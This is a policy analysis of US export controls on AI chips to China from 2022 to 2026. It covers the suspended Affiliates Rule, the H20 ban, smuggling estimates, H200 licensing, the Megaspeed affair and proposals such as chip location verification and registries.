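Officials had a new reason for concern in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was so good at hacking. The government acted quickly, but it restricted AI models first. According to an October 2026 analysis by the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after the company had released one of that class for general use. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited its release of a new model at the government's request.

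Commerce could do this in days because it was dealing with an American company it could phone, and a reseller in Kuala Lumpur is much harder to reach. There is no clear sign that the same worry led BIS to increase its checks on chip buyers that summer, and the 2027 budget request would have been in preparation before Mythos appeared.

The chip rule that BIS issued in November 2026 seems to have been a response to the allegations against Megaspeed and the turmoil at the top of Nvidia more than to concern about models. It came only weeks after the scandal but seven months after Mythos, and National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) ties the "nearly immediate" new rules to the scandal. Concern about models may still have helped to shape the rule, since the title of its press release included the words "American Super Intelligence Technology".

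### A rule given up for a trade truce

Until late September 2025, the Entity List applied only to the organisations named on it, so a blacklisted company could buy goods through a legally separate subsidiary. BIS then closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties in total, such as one in which two of them held 30% and 20%.

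The rule was in force for about six weeks. At the end of October, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend new controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called the delay one of the administration's key concessions.

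BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year without ever saying that subsidiaries of blacklisted firms had become less dangerous. According to Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* (2025), BIS promised to keep evaluating the security risks during the suspension, after which the requirements would return automatically.

The Affiliates Rule's requirements did not return on schedule. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the US-China trade truce would run for two more months, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS extended the rule's suspension to match, through 10 January 2027. It gave no substantive reason beyond the need to extend the pause, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The rule's text is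 unchanged, and its requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026).

The suspension probably makes little difference to sales of the most powerful AI chips, because Chinese-owned companies already need a licence to buy those anywhere. The suspended rule matters more for ordinary goods that only listed companies have trouble buying, such as less powerful processors and factory equipment. The rule would also do little against a typical shell company, whose owner on paper is not listed. BIS can ask about ownership, but control through a friend or an employee doesn't count towards the 50% threshold.

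The episode does show that the administration was willing to trade away a security measure while its view of the danger stayed the same. It may have held back elsewhere too. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that BIS had been told to avoid tough moves against China during trade talks.

Criminal enforcement continued after the truce. Prosecutors have announced five of their six known AI chip cases since then, including the largest, the Supermicro case. The investigations had begun earlier, and a court case is much harder to call off than a regulation. Someone planning to smuggle eight chips in 2026 could expect more lenient trade policy, but not more lenient prosecution.

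### Other explanations

Commercial interest accounts for most of the retreats. Reagan took a harder line on Moscow than Carter had, but he lifted Carter's embargoes on grain and on phosphate for fertiliser. European governments wanted their pipeline contracts, MITI existed to promote industry, and the Trump administration wanted rare earths and export revenue. Commercial interest explains Exodus much less well, since Customs kept it going while American electronics firms complained that it was costing them sales.

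Scandal explains when governments act better than perceived threat does, since they had often known about the problem for some time. American officials learned by 1977 that the Soviet military was using trucks from the Kama River plant, which was full of American equipment. This became a public controversy only in late 1979, when an official described the diversion to a congressional committee, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan followed within weeks. Even then, the Commerce Department found no violation, because the licences hadn't restricted how the Soviets could use the trucks. The 1985 letter about Toshiba Machine also had little effect until newspapers had the story.

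Whether a sale causes a scandal depends partly on how threatening the buyer seems, though. Toshiba's sale of machine tools became a scandal because people feared Soviet submarines, and finding a few chips at a Chinese military university causes more outrage than finding the same chips at a hospital would.

Agency capacity limits how far either of them can go. The Customs Service could launch Exodus quickly because it already had thousands of officers at American ports and needed only money and instructions to assign some of them to exports. BIS has no such reserve, so it must hire and train agents and find posts for them in foreign cities. If Congress grants the 2027 request in full, the new agents' first cases will probably not reach court until about 2029.

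## What has happened to enforcement and smuggling after a change of rules?

Smugglers have adapted to changes in US rules on AI chips within weeks or months, while the first public cases have come one to three years later. It is much harder to tell whether a stricter rule increased smuggling or a looser one reduced it, because other things were changing too. Each time the rules changed, Nvidia was also releasing faster chips and Chinese demand was growing, and sometimes Beijing changed its own policy. Nobody counts smuggled chips month by month either, so some of the jumps in the estimates come from the assumptions behind them.

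### The first controls and the first arrests

The US government first restricted AI chip exports in October 2022 and made the first known arrests under those controls in August 2025, 34 months later. The first guilty pleas followed that October, and the first known prison sentence came in June 2026, 44 months after the controls began.

There may have been little smuggling to prosecute in the first year of the controls, because until October 2023 Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Grunewald and Aird forecast only hundreds of smuggled chips for 2023. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist estimated 140,000 and Epoch AI estimated 169,000.

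This jump suggests that the October 2023 rule turned lawful demand into smuggling. But the H100 also became far more plentiful in 2024, Chinese developers were racing to catch up with ChatGPT, and the estimates for 2023 and 2024 used different methods. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2024 rise from 18% of the year's smuggling in the first quarter to 33% in the last. They can't show how quickly smugglers responded, because Epoch AI spread the annual total across the quarters in line with H100 production one quarter earlier.

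Agents made the first arrests 22 months after the October 2023 rule. If smuggling ran at an even pace in 2025, about 330,000 chips reached China between the start of 2024 and those arrests.

### Three months without the H20

The H20 episode comes closest to a clean experiment, because the government imposed a restriction and reversed it within three months. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the October 2023 limits. It has about 15% of an H100's total processing performance but more memory, which helps when running trained models. In April 2025 the Commerce Department blocked sales to China by requiring a licence. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government would let it sell the chip again, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*.

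The Financial Times then reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had entered China illegally in those three months. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). The most popular chip was the B200, which has more than twice the processing performance of an H100. Several Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May, about a month after the ban, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025).

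The $1 billion that the Financial Times documented is a minimum, because it covers only the sales that reporters could see, and there is no matching figure for the three months before the ban. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The documented sales do not show an increase by themselves, since Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2024 works out at about 52,000 H100e. But that estimate tries to cover the whole trade, and the true total during the ban was probably well above 44,000 H100e.

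Epoch AI built a surge into its estimate. It divided 2025 into periods before, during and after the ban, and assumed that a Chinese vendor would normally sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For the ban period, it raised the upper end to a rate of 40,000 a year to account for Gate of the Era, the reseller with almost $400 million of sales in the Financial Times report. The estimated surge is therefore partly based on that report and can't be used to confirm it.

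The other complication is that Nvidia's newest generation of chips, which includes the B200, became available at about the time of the H20 ban. Prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants moved to it as soon as it was available. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their total computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e. Smugglers would surely have switched to the faster chip even if the H20 had stayed on sale.

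Buyers also had a good reason to smuggle before the ban. According to Epoch AI, China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e, by the time sales stopped. That is about $82,000 per H100e, compared with about $23,000 for the chips in the Financial Times report. The comparison overstates the price advantage of smuggled chips, since H20 buyers were also paying for memory, but a company that mainly wanted processing power could get it for less on the black market than by buying H20s legally.

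Sales of smuggled chips seem to have slowed when the United States lifted its ban on the H20, a change that Epoch AI notes appeared to reduce demand at first. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, so Chinese companies still couldn't buy many of the chips, and it is unclear whether smuggling picked up again. Because lawful sales did not fully resume, the episode is not a clean test of whether lifting a ban reduces smuggling.

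Public evidence of how sellers responded to the rule change is mostly about large ones. Gate of the Era accounted for about 40% of the $1 billion in reported sales. Reporters were more likely to find contracts at big resellers than at market stalls, so small dealers may have benefited too. Nvidia responded to the report by saying that building data centres with smuggled products was inefficient, but that matters less to a laboratory that wants one server than to a company that wants a thousand.

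Prosecutors later brought charges over some of the trade that took place during the ban. They announced the Supermicro charges about ten months after the $510 million of servers had gone to China, which is fast for these cases.

### A year of doubt over Chinese subsidiaries

In May 2025, a month into the H20 ban, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The announcement accidentally created doubt about an older rule that bars Chinese companies from buying chips through their subsidiaries abroad.

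BIS had introduced that restriction in November 2023, in the part of its regulations that covers particular buyers and uses. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved it to the part that covers destinations, as one piece of the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, the duty to get a licence for, say, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company was in a provision that BIS was no longer enforcing, so sellers could reasonably ask whether it still applied.

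BIS answered more than a year later, on Sunday, 31 May 2026, in what Rosenbaum and Levitt called "a rare weekend release". BIS explained that companies had asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement and wrote, "The answer is yes." It reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* also traces the guidance to questions from industry.

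Sellers had some warning before then. In its January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS stated that it would still presume refusal of applications to send chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, which makes little sense unless such sales needed a licence. However, a seller who thought no licence was needed had no reason to read how BIS would judge applications.

Nobody knows how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime. One source told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026). If so, this route rivalled smuggling. But that is one anonymous source's guess, and the true number would be much smaller if any large supplier kept applying for licences. The article suggests that the loophole could help explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. Malaysia was also building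 data centres for American companies and for Chinese customers who only rented the chips, so the rise doesn't show who owned them.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the loophole "a HUGE problem". He also worried that subsidiaries could have used it to order chips of their own design from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He said the guidance was unclear on that point.

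The guidance did not lead to a visible crackdown. Data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence could go on using them "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. BIS limited this to "bona fide operators" of data centres but didn't define the term, according to a Baker McKenzie (2026) alert for Japanese clients. Baker McKenzie read the concession as a partial exception to the general ban on dealing in illegally exported goods, and advised operators to recheck their obligations whenever they took on customers or added capacity.

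No penalty for a sale to a Chinese subsidiary in that period is publicly known. Criminal charges would be difficult because a seller accused of willfully breaking the law could point to BIS's own announcement. BIS could still impose a civil fine. The confusion was probably worse for small resellers. A shop that sells two servers to a Chinese firm's Singapore office is less likely than a server maker to ask lawyers what a moved paragraph means, and more likely to rely on the headline that Washington had dropped the rule.

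### Did the 2023 rule already cover renting?

In November 2026 BIS made a second, more contentious claim about what companies should have known since 2023. It said the restriction it introduced that year already covered some renting.

The 2023 text requires a licence when chips are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Holland & Knight reports that BIS now reads "for" to include chips exported on behalf of such a company, for instance if the company is the indirect purchaser or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

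Lawyers have raised several objections:

- BIS had long told companies that selling computing power as a service wasn't an export, because "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and calls it widely cited. BIS first gave an opinion to that effect in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, which concludes that the controls did not bar remote access before November 2026.
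- BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. Congress hasn't passed the bill, so it is also uncertain whether BIS has the authority for everything in the new rule.
- The 2023 rule didn't expressly mention renting, and in 2025 BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce restrictions that would have limited it, according to the National Law Review (2026). Its authors describe BIS's position as retroactive.

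BIS has a reasonable answer to the first objection. Its old opinions were about whether renting out computing power is an export, whereas the 2023 rule covers the earlier step of shipping the chips to the data centre, which plainly is one. If a Malaysian company builds a data centre that only a Beijing developer will use, it's plausible to say that the chips are "for" the Beijing developer. The case is weaker where the Chinese company uses 55% and other customers use the rest, because a seller could not have guessed from the 2023 text that the threshold was half.

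BIS's May 2025 warning about the Entity List also weakens its position. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* describes the warning as applying to companies that train models for Chinese parties "even where no export violation occurs". BIS would hardly have needed to make this threat if it thought its existing rules already forbade most such arrangements.

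American courts can reject an agency's reading of its own rule if that reading would unfairly surprise people. The Supreme Court did so in 2012, in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham*, where the Labor Department had let an industry follow a different reading for decades. Three years is much shorter than that, and courts defer more to the government on national security, so a data centre couldn't count on winning. BIS normally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so every sale since November 2023 could still lead to one.

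The dispute makes smuggling harder to measure. Epoch AI left rented chips out of its total because it regarded renting them as generally permitted. If BIS's reading is right, some of those chips were illegal exports, and there was more illegal trade before November 2026 than estimated, even though no additional chips entered China.

### Licences for the H200

The US government loosened the rules on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. On the same day, prosecutors unsealed the Operation Gatekeeper case, in which the defendants allegedly smuggled H200s.

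When BIS changed to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records, which showed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and received approval for more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026).

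Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, all of them on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. These four companies account for 31% of the total, which McGuire called "astonishing". The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use intermediaries that might be fronts for smuggling. If that is correct, licensed sales could have become a source of diverted chips, though an application doesn't show that any chips were diverted.

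Very few of the approved chips arrived. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the records carry the label "Approved, not shipped". No H200s had been delivered by May 2026, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped the shipments. If Grunewald's estimate of about 40,000 H200s in mainland China is right, those chips amount to less than 5% of the approvals and have about a twelfth of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025.

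Legal supply therefore can't have done much to reduce smuggling in 2026. The earlier periods offer some evidence about what a larger supply might do:

| Period | Best Nvidia data-centre chip that China could buy legally | Estimate of smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800, about as fast as an H100 | Hundreds of chips in 2023 |
| 2024 | H20, about 15% of an H100 | 140,000 to 169,000 chips |
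| Mid-April to mid-July 2025 | None comparable | At least 24,000 chips, from documented sales alone |
| 2026 | H200 with a licence, but few deliveries | None by the same methods |

Smuggling was low when China could legally buy a chip close to Nvidia's best, and high when it could legally buy large numbers of a much weaker one. This is consistent with legal supply reducing smuggling only if the legal chip is good enough. But it is weak evidence on which to base a policy, because Chinese demand was also much lower in 2023 and smugglers were still building their networks. An H200 in 2026 is also further behind the best chip than an H800 was in 2023. It has less than half the processing performance of a B200, so companies that want the newest hardware would still have a reason to smuggle it.

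The loosening changed almost nothing for small buyers. The smallest of the four approvals that Outlook India lists was for 4,000 chips. The H100 is weak enough to qualify for case-by-case review, but a seller would hardly go through that process for an order as small as Shenzhen University's three cards. People who want a few chips still buy them from local traders, who may have smuggled them.

Prosecutors carried on regardless, and announced four of their six known AI chip cases on or after the day Trump cleared the H200.

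### Russia after February 2022

Russia is a larger test of what happens when governments suddenly restrict electronics exports. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States announced controls on semiconductors, computers, telecommunications equipment and much else. More than 30 other governments adopted similar controls. Far fewer governments restrict AI chip exports to China, so the controls on Russia were more likely to work.

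Russian imports of the restricted goods fell sharply in the spring of 2022, then recovered as traders found new routes. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated in January 2024 that Russia had imported almost $9 billion of goods with the most battlefield uses in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the controls. Much of this came through mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped after the invasion, including exports of restricted goods.

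The controls still made the goods more expensive. A Bank of Finland study found that the prices of controlled products that China sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar products sold elsewhere. Rerouting kept the trade going, but Russia paid much more, roughly as Chinese buyers do for smuggled AI chips.

Enforcement followed about a year later. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, whose prosecutors and agents in about a dozen American cities pursue illegal exports to Russia, China and Iran. By September 2024 it had brought 24 criminal cases, four times the number of known AI chip investigations in less than half the time, although it covers many more kinds of goods. Many of the Russian cases involved inexpensive components that an individual trader had ordered from American distributors,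 so prosecutors will pursue small shipments when the buyer is an army at war.

Some cases took far longer. In October 2026 the American company Extreme Networks agreed to pay about $2 million over sales of networking equipment to Avangard, a Russian defence manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Too Late For A Declination* (2026). A small group of employees at a foreign subsidiary was responsible. The company reported itself only when the press was about to publish the story, so it lost the chance to avoid any penalty from the Justice Department. The case rested on sanctions against Avangard's majority owner, so it did not result directly from the 2022 controls, but it shows that the government will spend years on a matter that ends in a fairly small fine.

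Most of the components restricted for Russia were ordinary chips that cost a few dollars and that many companies make, so tracing them wasn't realistic. The AI chips restricted for China cost $25,000 or more and come mostly from one designer, which should make diversion easier to find. However, the American government didn't sell Russia a licensed version of the same goods or suspend its controls during trade talks, as it did with China.

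### Delay, displacement and small deals

Smugglers can earn a lot before they are punished. At the earlier profit of about $212,000 per eight-chip server, somebody who sold one a month for the 22 months between the October 2023 rule and the first arrests would have made about $4.7 million. Civil measures aren't always quicker than criminal ones. Nvidia cut off sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the government didn't add the company to the Entity List until November 2026, more than two years after authorities began investigating it, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

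Each restriction has also moved some of the trade elsewhere. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the H20 could buy smuggled B200s, and companies that couldn't own chips in China rented them in South-East Asia or perhaps bought them through subsidiaries there. The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. If smugglers respond to the November 2026 rule as Russia's suppliers did, they will look for countries where a buyer still needs no licence. India is one candidate, since C4ADS found that it was already on the route for some small shipments from 2023 to 2025.

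No count exists of small deals before and after any of these changes. Chinese universities and military institutes were buying restricted chips one or two at a time before the October 2023 rule, and they were still doing so in October 2026, after a ban, a reversal and a licensing scheme. Rule changes probably affect such buyers mostly by changing how much they pay and how long they wait. A laboratory that needs two chips can pay double for them, but a company that needs 20,000 may have to change its plans.

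The non-enforcement announcement of May 2025 may have had a bigger effect on what officials could see, because BIS did not receive the certificates that small buyers would have had to sign. Until 19 November 2026, a new company in Kuala Lumpur could buy eight chips without telling BIS anything.

The November rule is too new to judge. By early December it had been in force for a little over two weeks, and its grace periods for shipments and data centres had not yet ended. The first trade figures may also be hard to interpret, because a drop in chip imports to Malaysia could result from less smuggling, a backlog of lawful applications at BIS, or buyers stocking up before the rule took effect.

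## What would bring tighter enforcement on small transactions?

Governments would probably police small sales more closely if finding them became much cheaper, or if a small number of chips could do much more harm. Scandals and bigger budgets also tighten enforcement, but they mostly lead to investigations of large buyers. The November 2026 rule, for example, followed a scandal over a company that had bought at least 136,000 chips. It requires a licence for even a single chip in five more countries, but gives BIS no new way to notice a reseller who sells one server without a licence.

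### The Megaspeed affair

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. That year it joined Nvidia's partner programme for cloud companies, gaining priority access to new chips, and named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a main partner, according to GZERO Media. By November 2025 its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to a Bloomberg figure in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

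The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed an executive, Alice Huang, according to a government statement summarised by MeriTalk, a trade publication. Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her but barred her from returning, The Korea Times reports. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), later testified that Nvidia did so after Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

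The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, and the government took no public action against Megaspeed for 17 months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had favoured restricting the company for months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Then, in November 2026, events moved quickly:

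- 8 November: after press reports about a relationship with Alice Huang, Jensen Huang tells Nvidia's staff that he has been unfaithful to his wife and will cooperate with an independent investigation into the security concerns.
- 11 November: Nvidia's directors accept his resignation, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Exact Tick-Tock'* (2026). The company announces it the next day.
- 13 November: Bessent complains publicly that Commerce still hasn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List.
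- 16 November: BIS announces the new rule on chip exports and remote access.
- 23 November: Commerce adds Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List. On the same day, Nvidia announces that its board has reinstated Huang.
- 30 November: Nvidia says it will make some foreign cloud companies use software that tracks the location of their chips.

President Trump took credit for Jensen Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia's CEO, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, but on 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any.

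The allegations against Megaspeed and Alice Huang are unproven. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls, and China calls the spying accusations against Huang groundless. According to MeriTalk, the US attorney general said investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy.

### Why the government waited and then acted within days

The trade truce with China explains the Megaspeed delay better than a lack of suspicion does, because officials had suspected the company since 2024. Commerce had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the month of the truce, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A gap of more than a year suggests that the department had largely stopped using the list, not just spared one company.

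Nvidia's influence is another possible reason. Its general counsel led a $10 million lobbying campaign for chip sales to China and spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. House Democrats are investigating whether the company influenced the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed, but so far nobody has shown that it did.

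Investigators sometimes also keep quiet to avoid alerting a suspect. That reason is weak here, because agents had already interviewed Alice Huang in June 2025.

The scandal made it more embarrassing to wait than to act, and Commerce lost control of part of the decision. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, although BIS issued it. Work on remote access had already begun. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House had added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres to a pending bill. The scandal therefore probably settled a long-running argument within the administration. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was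 Exploiting*, 2026).

The Entity List decision had little immediate effect, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, noticed that Commerce had left out a designation that would have extended the listing to foreign-made goods, which matters because most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, though, a separate rule already covers advanced chips made abroad, and BIS will now refuse licence applications for Megaspeed by default.

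### Would another scandal reach small sales?

The Megaspeed scandal made it harder for honest customers to buy even a few chips. Buyers now face a new licence requirement, and GZERO Media reports that Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The halt cut off universities that wanted one server as well as companies that wanted a thousand.

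It did much less to help officials find illegal small sales. Senators asked about Megaspeed, and Nvidia tightened its checks on cloud companies. Shaoyu Yuan of New York University expects the political damage to bring longer licence reviews or "tougher conditions on signing big deals", according to WSOC-TV's *Nvidia faces challenges despite Huang's return*. In the same month, Reuters reported that Chinese military universities had bought H200s two at a time, and no prosecution over those purchases is publicly known.

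A small sale could still cause a scandal if people feared the buyer enough. Four machine tools were enough to cause the Toshiba affair because they went to a Soviet shipyard. The equivalent today might be one server that investigators traced to a weapons laboratory, or to a group that had used it to attack a hospital's computers. BIS would then have to explain why it had never checked the seller.

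The next possible trigger is Lutnick's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, which has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman. Democrats take control of Congress in January and also plan investigations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Fury in Congress Over Huang's Reinstatement as Lawmakers Move Forward With Hearings* (2026). BIS might start visiting more small buyers if lawmakers ask how many it visited last year, but small dealers have little to fear if the questions are only about Megaspeed.

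### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification could make small sales much cheaper to police. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (Transformer, 2025) describes a method based on signal travel time. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to a chip, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Modern Nvidia chips can already produce this proof.

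No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within four milliseconds, the message has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

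The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too rough to find a building but easily good enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China.

Instead of visiting a thousand companies with one server each, BIS could have a computer time the replies of all 8,000 chips in minutes.

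The main weakness is that a smuggled chip can stop replying. A laboratory can run a model without an internet connection, so smuggled chips would often go silent, and honest owners' chips also go silent when they switch servers off or move them. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 10,000 small buyers are smugglers whose chips all go silent, and that 2% of the honest buyers have silent chips too. Officials would have about 300 buyers to visit instead of 10,000, and a third of them would be smugglers, so the method could help even if it never located a chip in China.

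### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips in data centres, in December 2025, and told Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips were in. Nvidia opposed a bill that would have made tracking compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

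Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him something different in private. He recalled that when he discussed the technical details with them, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account. Cost may not be a strong objection either. CSET concluded in September 2026 that signals from the chip were the cheapest way to meet the bill's requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

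Nvidia has also argued that there is too little smuggling to justify the effort, and that its supply chain is too complicated to follow. Huang told senators that the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer". But a complicated supply chain is a reason to track the chip itself, since a tracked chip can report its location no matter how many owners it has had.

Security is a stronger objection. In August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, the company warned that building "kill switches" or hidden access into chips would help hackers. Foreign customers who distrust such a feature could also turn to Chinese suppliers. Location checks don't have to include a way to switch a chip off, and Infobae reports that the current bill would only show where chips are. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require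 every advanced chip to verify its licence to operate before connecting. That bill would reach small buyers more directly than any other proposal, but it comes much closer to what Nvidia warned about.

Nvidia softened its position on 30 November, three days before Huang's Senate hearing. It said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence tool so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News. The requirement wouldn't cover most small buyers, such as a reseller or a university with one server, because they aren't AI cloud companies.

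### A register of owners, and rewards for informants

A chip registry would record who owns each chip, as governments do for cars. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed one in a 2023 working paper for the think tank CNAS. A seller would report the chip's serial number and its new owner, and inspectors would visit a random sample of owners.

A registry would help with small sales mainly because the last registered owner would have to explain a chip found elsewhere. A Gigabyte rack in Shanghai was traced to a Malaysian customer only because the company had kept its own record of the serial number. A registry would make it possible to trace even a single card that had passed through three shops. It would need to use the identity stored inside the chip, because external labels are easy to remove. Prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants took labels off with a hairdryer, GZERO Media reports.

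Most of the paperwork would fall on honest owners. A smuggler would register a chip and then not report its sale, so the registry would depend on inspections or location checks to catch false entries. The United States has taken a small step towards a registry by requiring sellers to report monthly on exempt sales to American-owned companies in five countries. Requiring reports on sales to every buyer of advanced chips would be a sign that BIS wanted to see small sales too.

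Rewards for informants would help officials learn of sales that leave almost no trace in trade records. Small deals involve few people, but at least the buyer and seller, and usually a courier, know about each one. Singapore's investigation into server fraud began with an anonymous tip-off. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would have BIS pay informants a share of the resulting fines.

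The rules of a BIS reward program would determine whether people reported small sales. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties in cases that bring in more than $1 million. If BIS copied that threshold, informants would usually get nothing for reporting small sales. At the earlier resale price of $51,500 per chip, the maximum civil penalty is $824,000 for a sale of eight chips and passes $1 million only at ten. A shell company may also fail to pay the penalty.

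BIS could instead pay informants a share of the value of the chips it seizes. The student who carried six chips through Singapore's airport received $600. A 10% reward on six chips worth $30,000 each would be $18,000, or 30 times as much. Smugglers would have to pay couriers more or trust fewer people. But BIS would have to sort through false and malicious tips, and people inside China would take a serious risk by informing.

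### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

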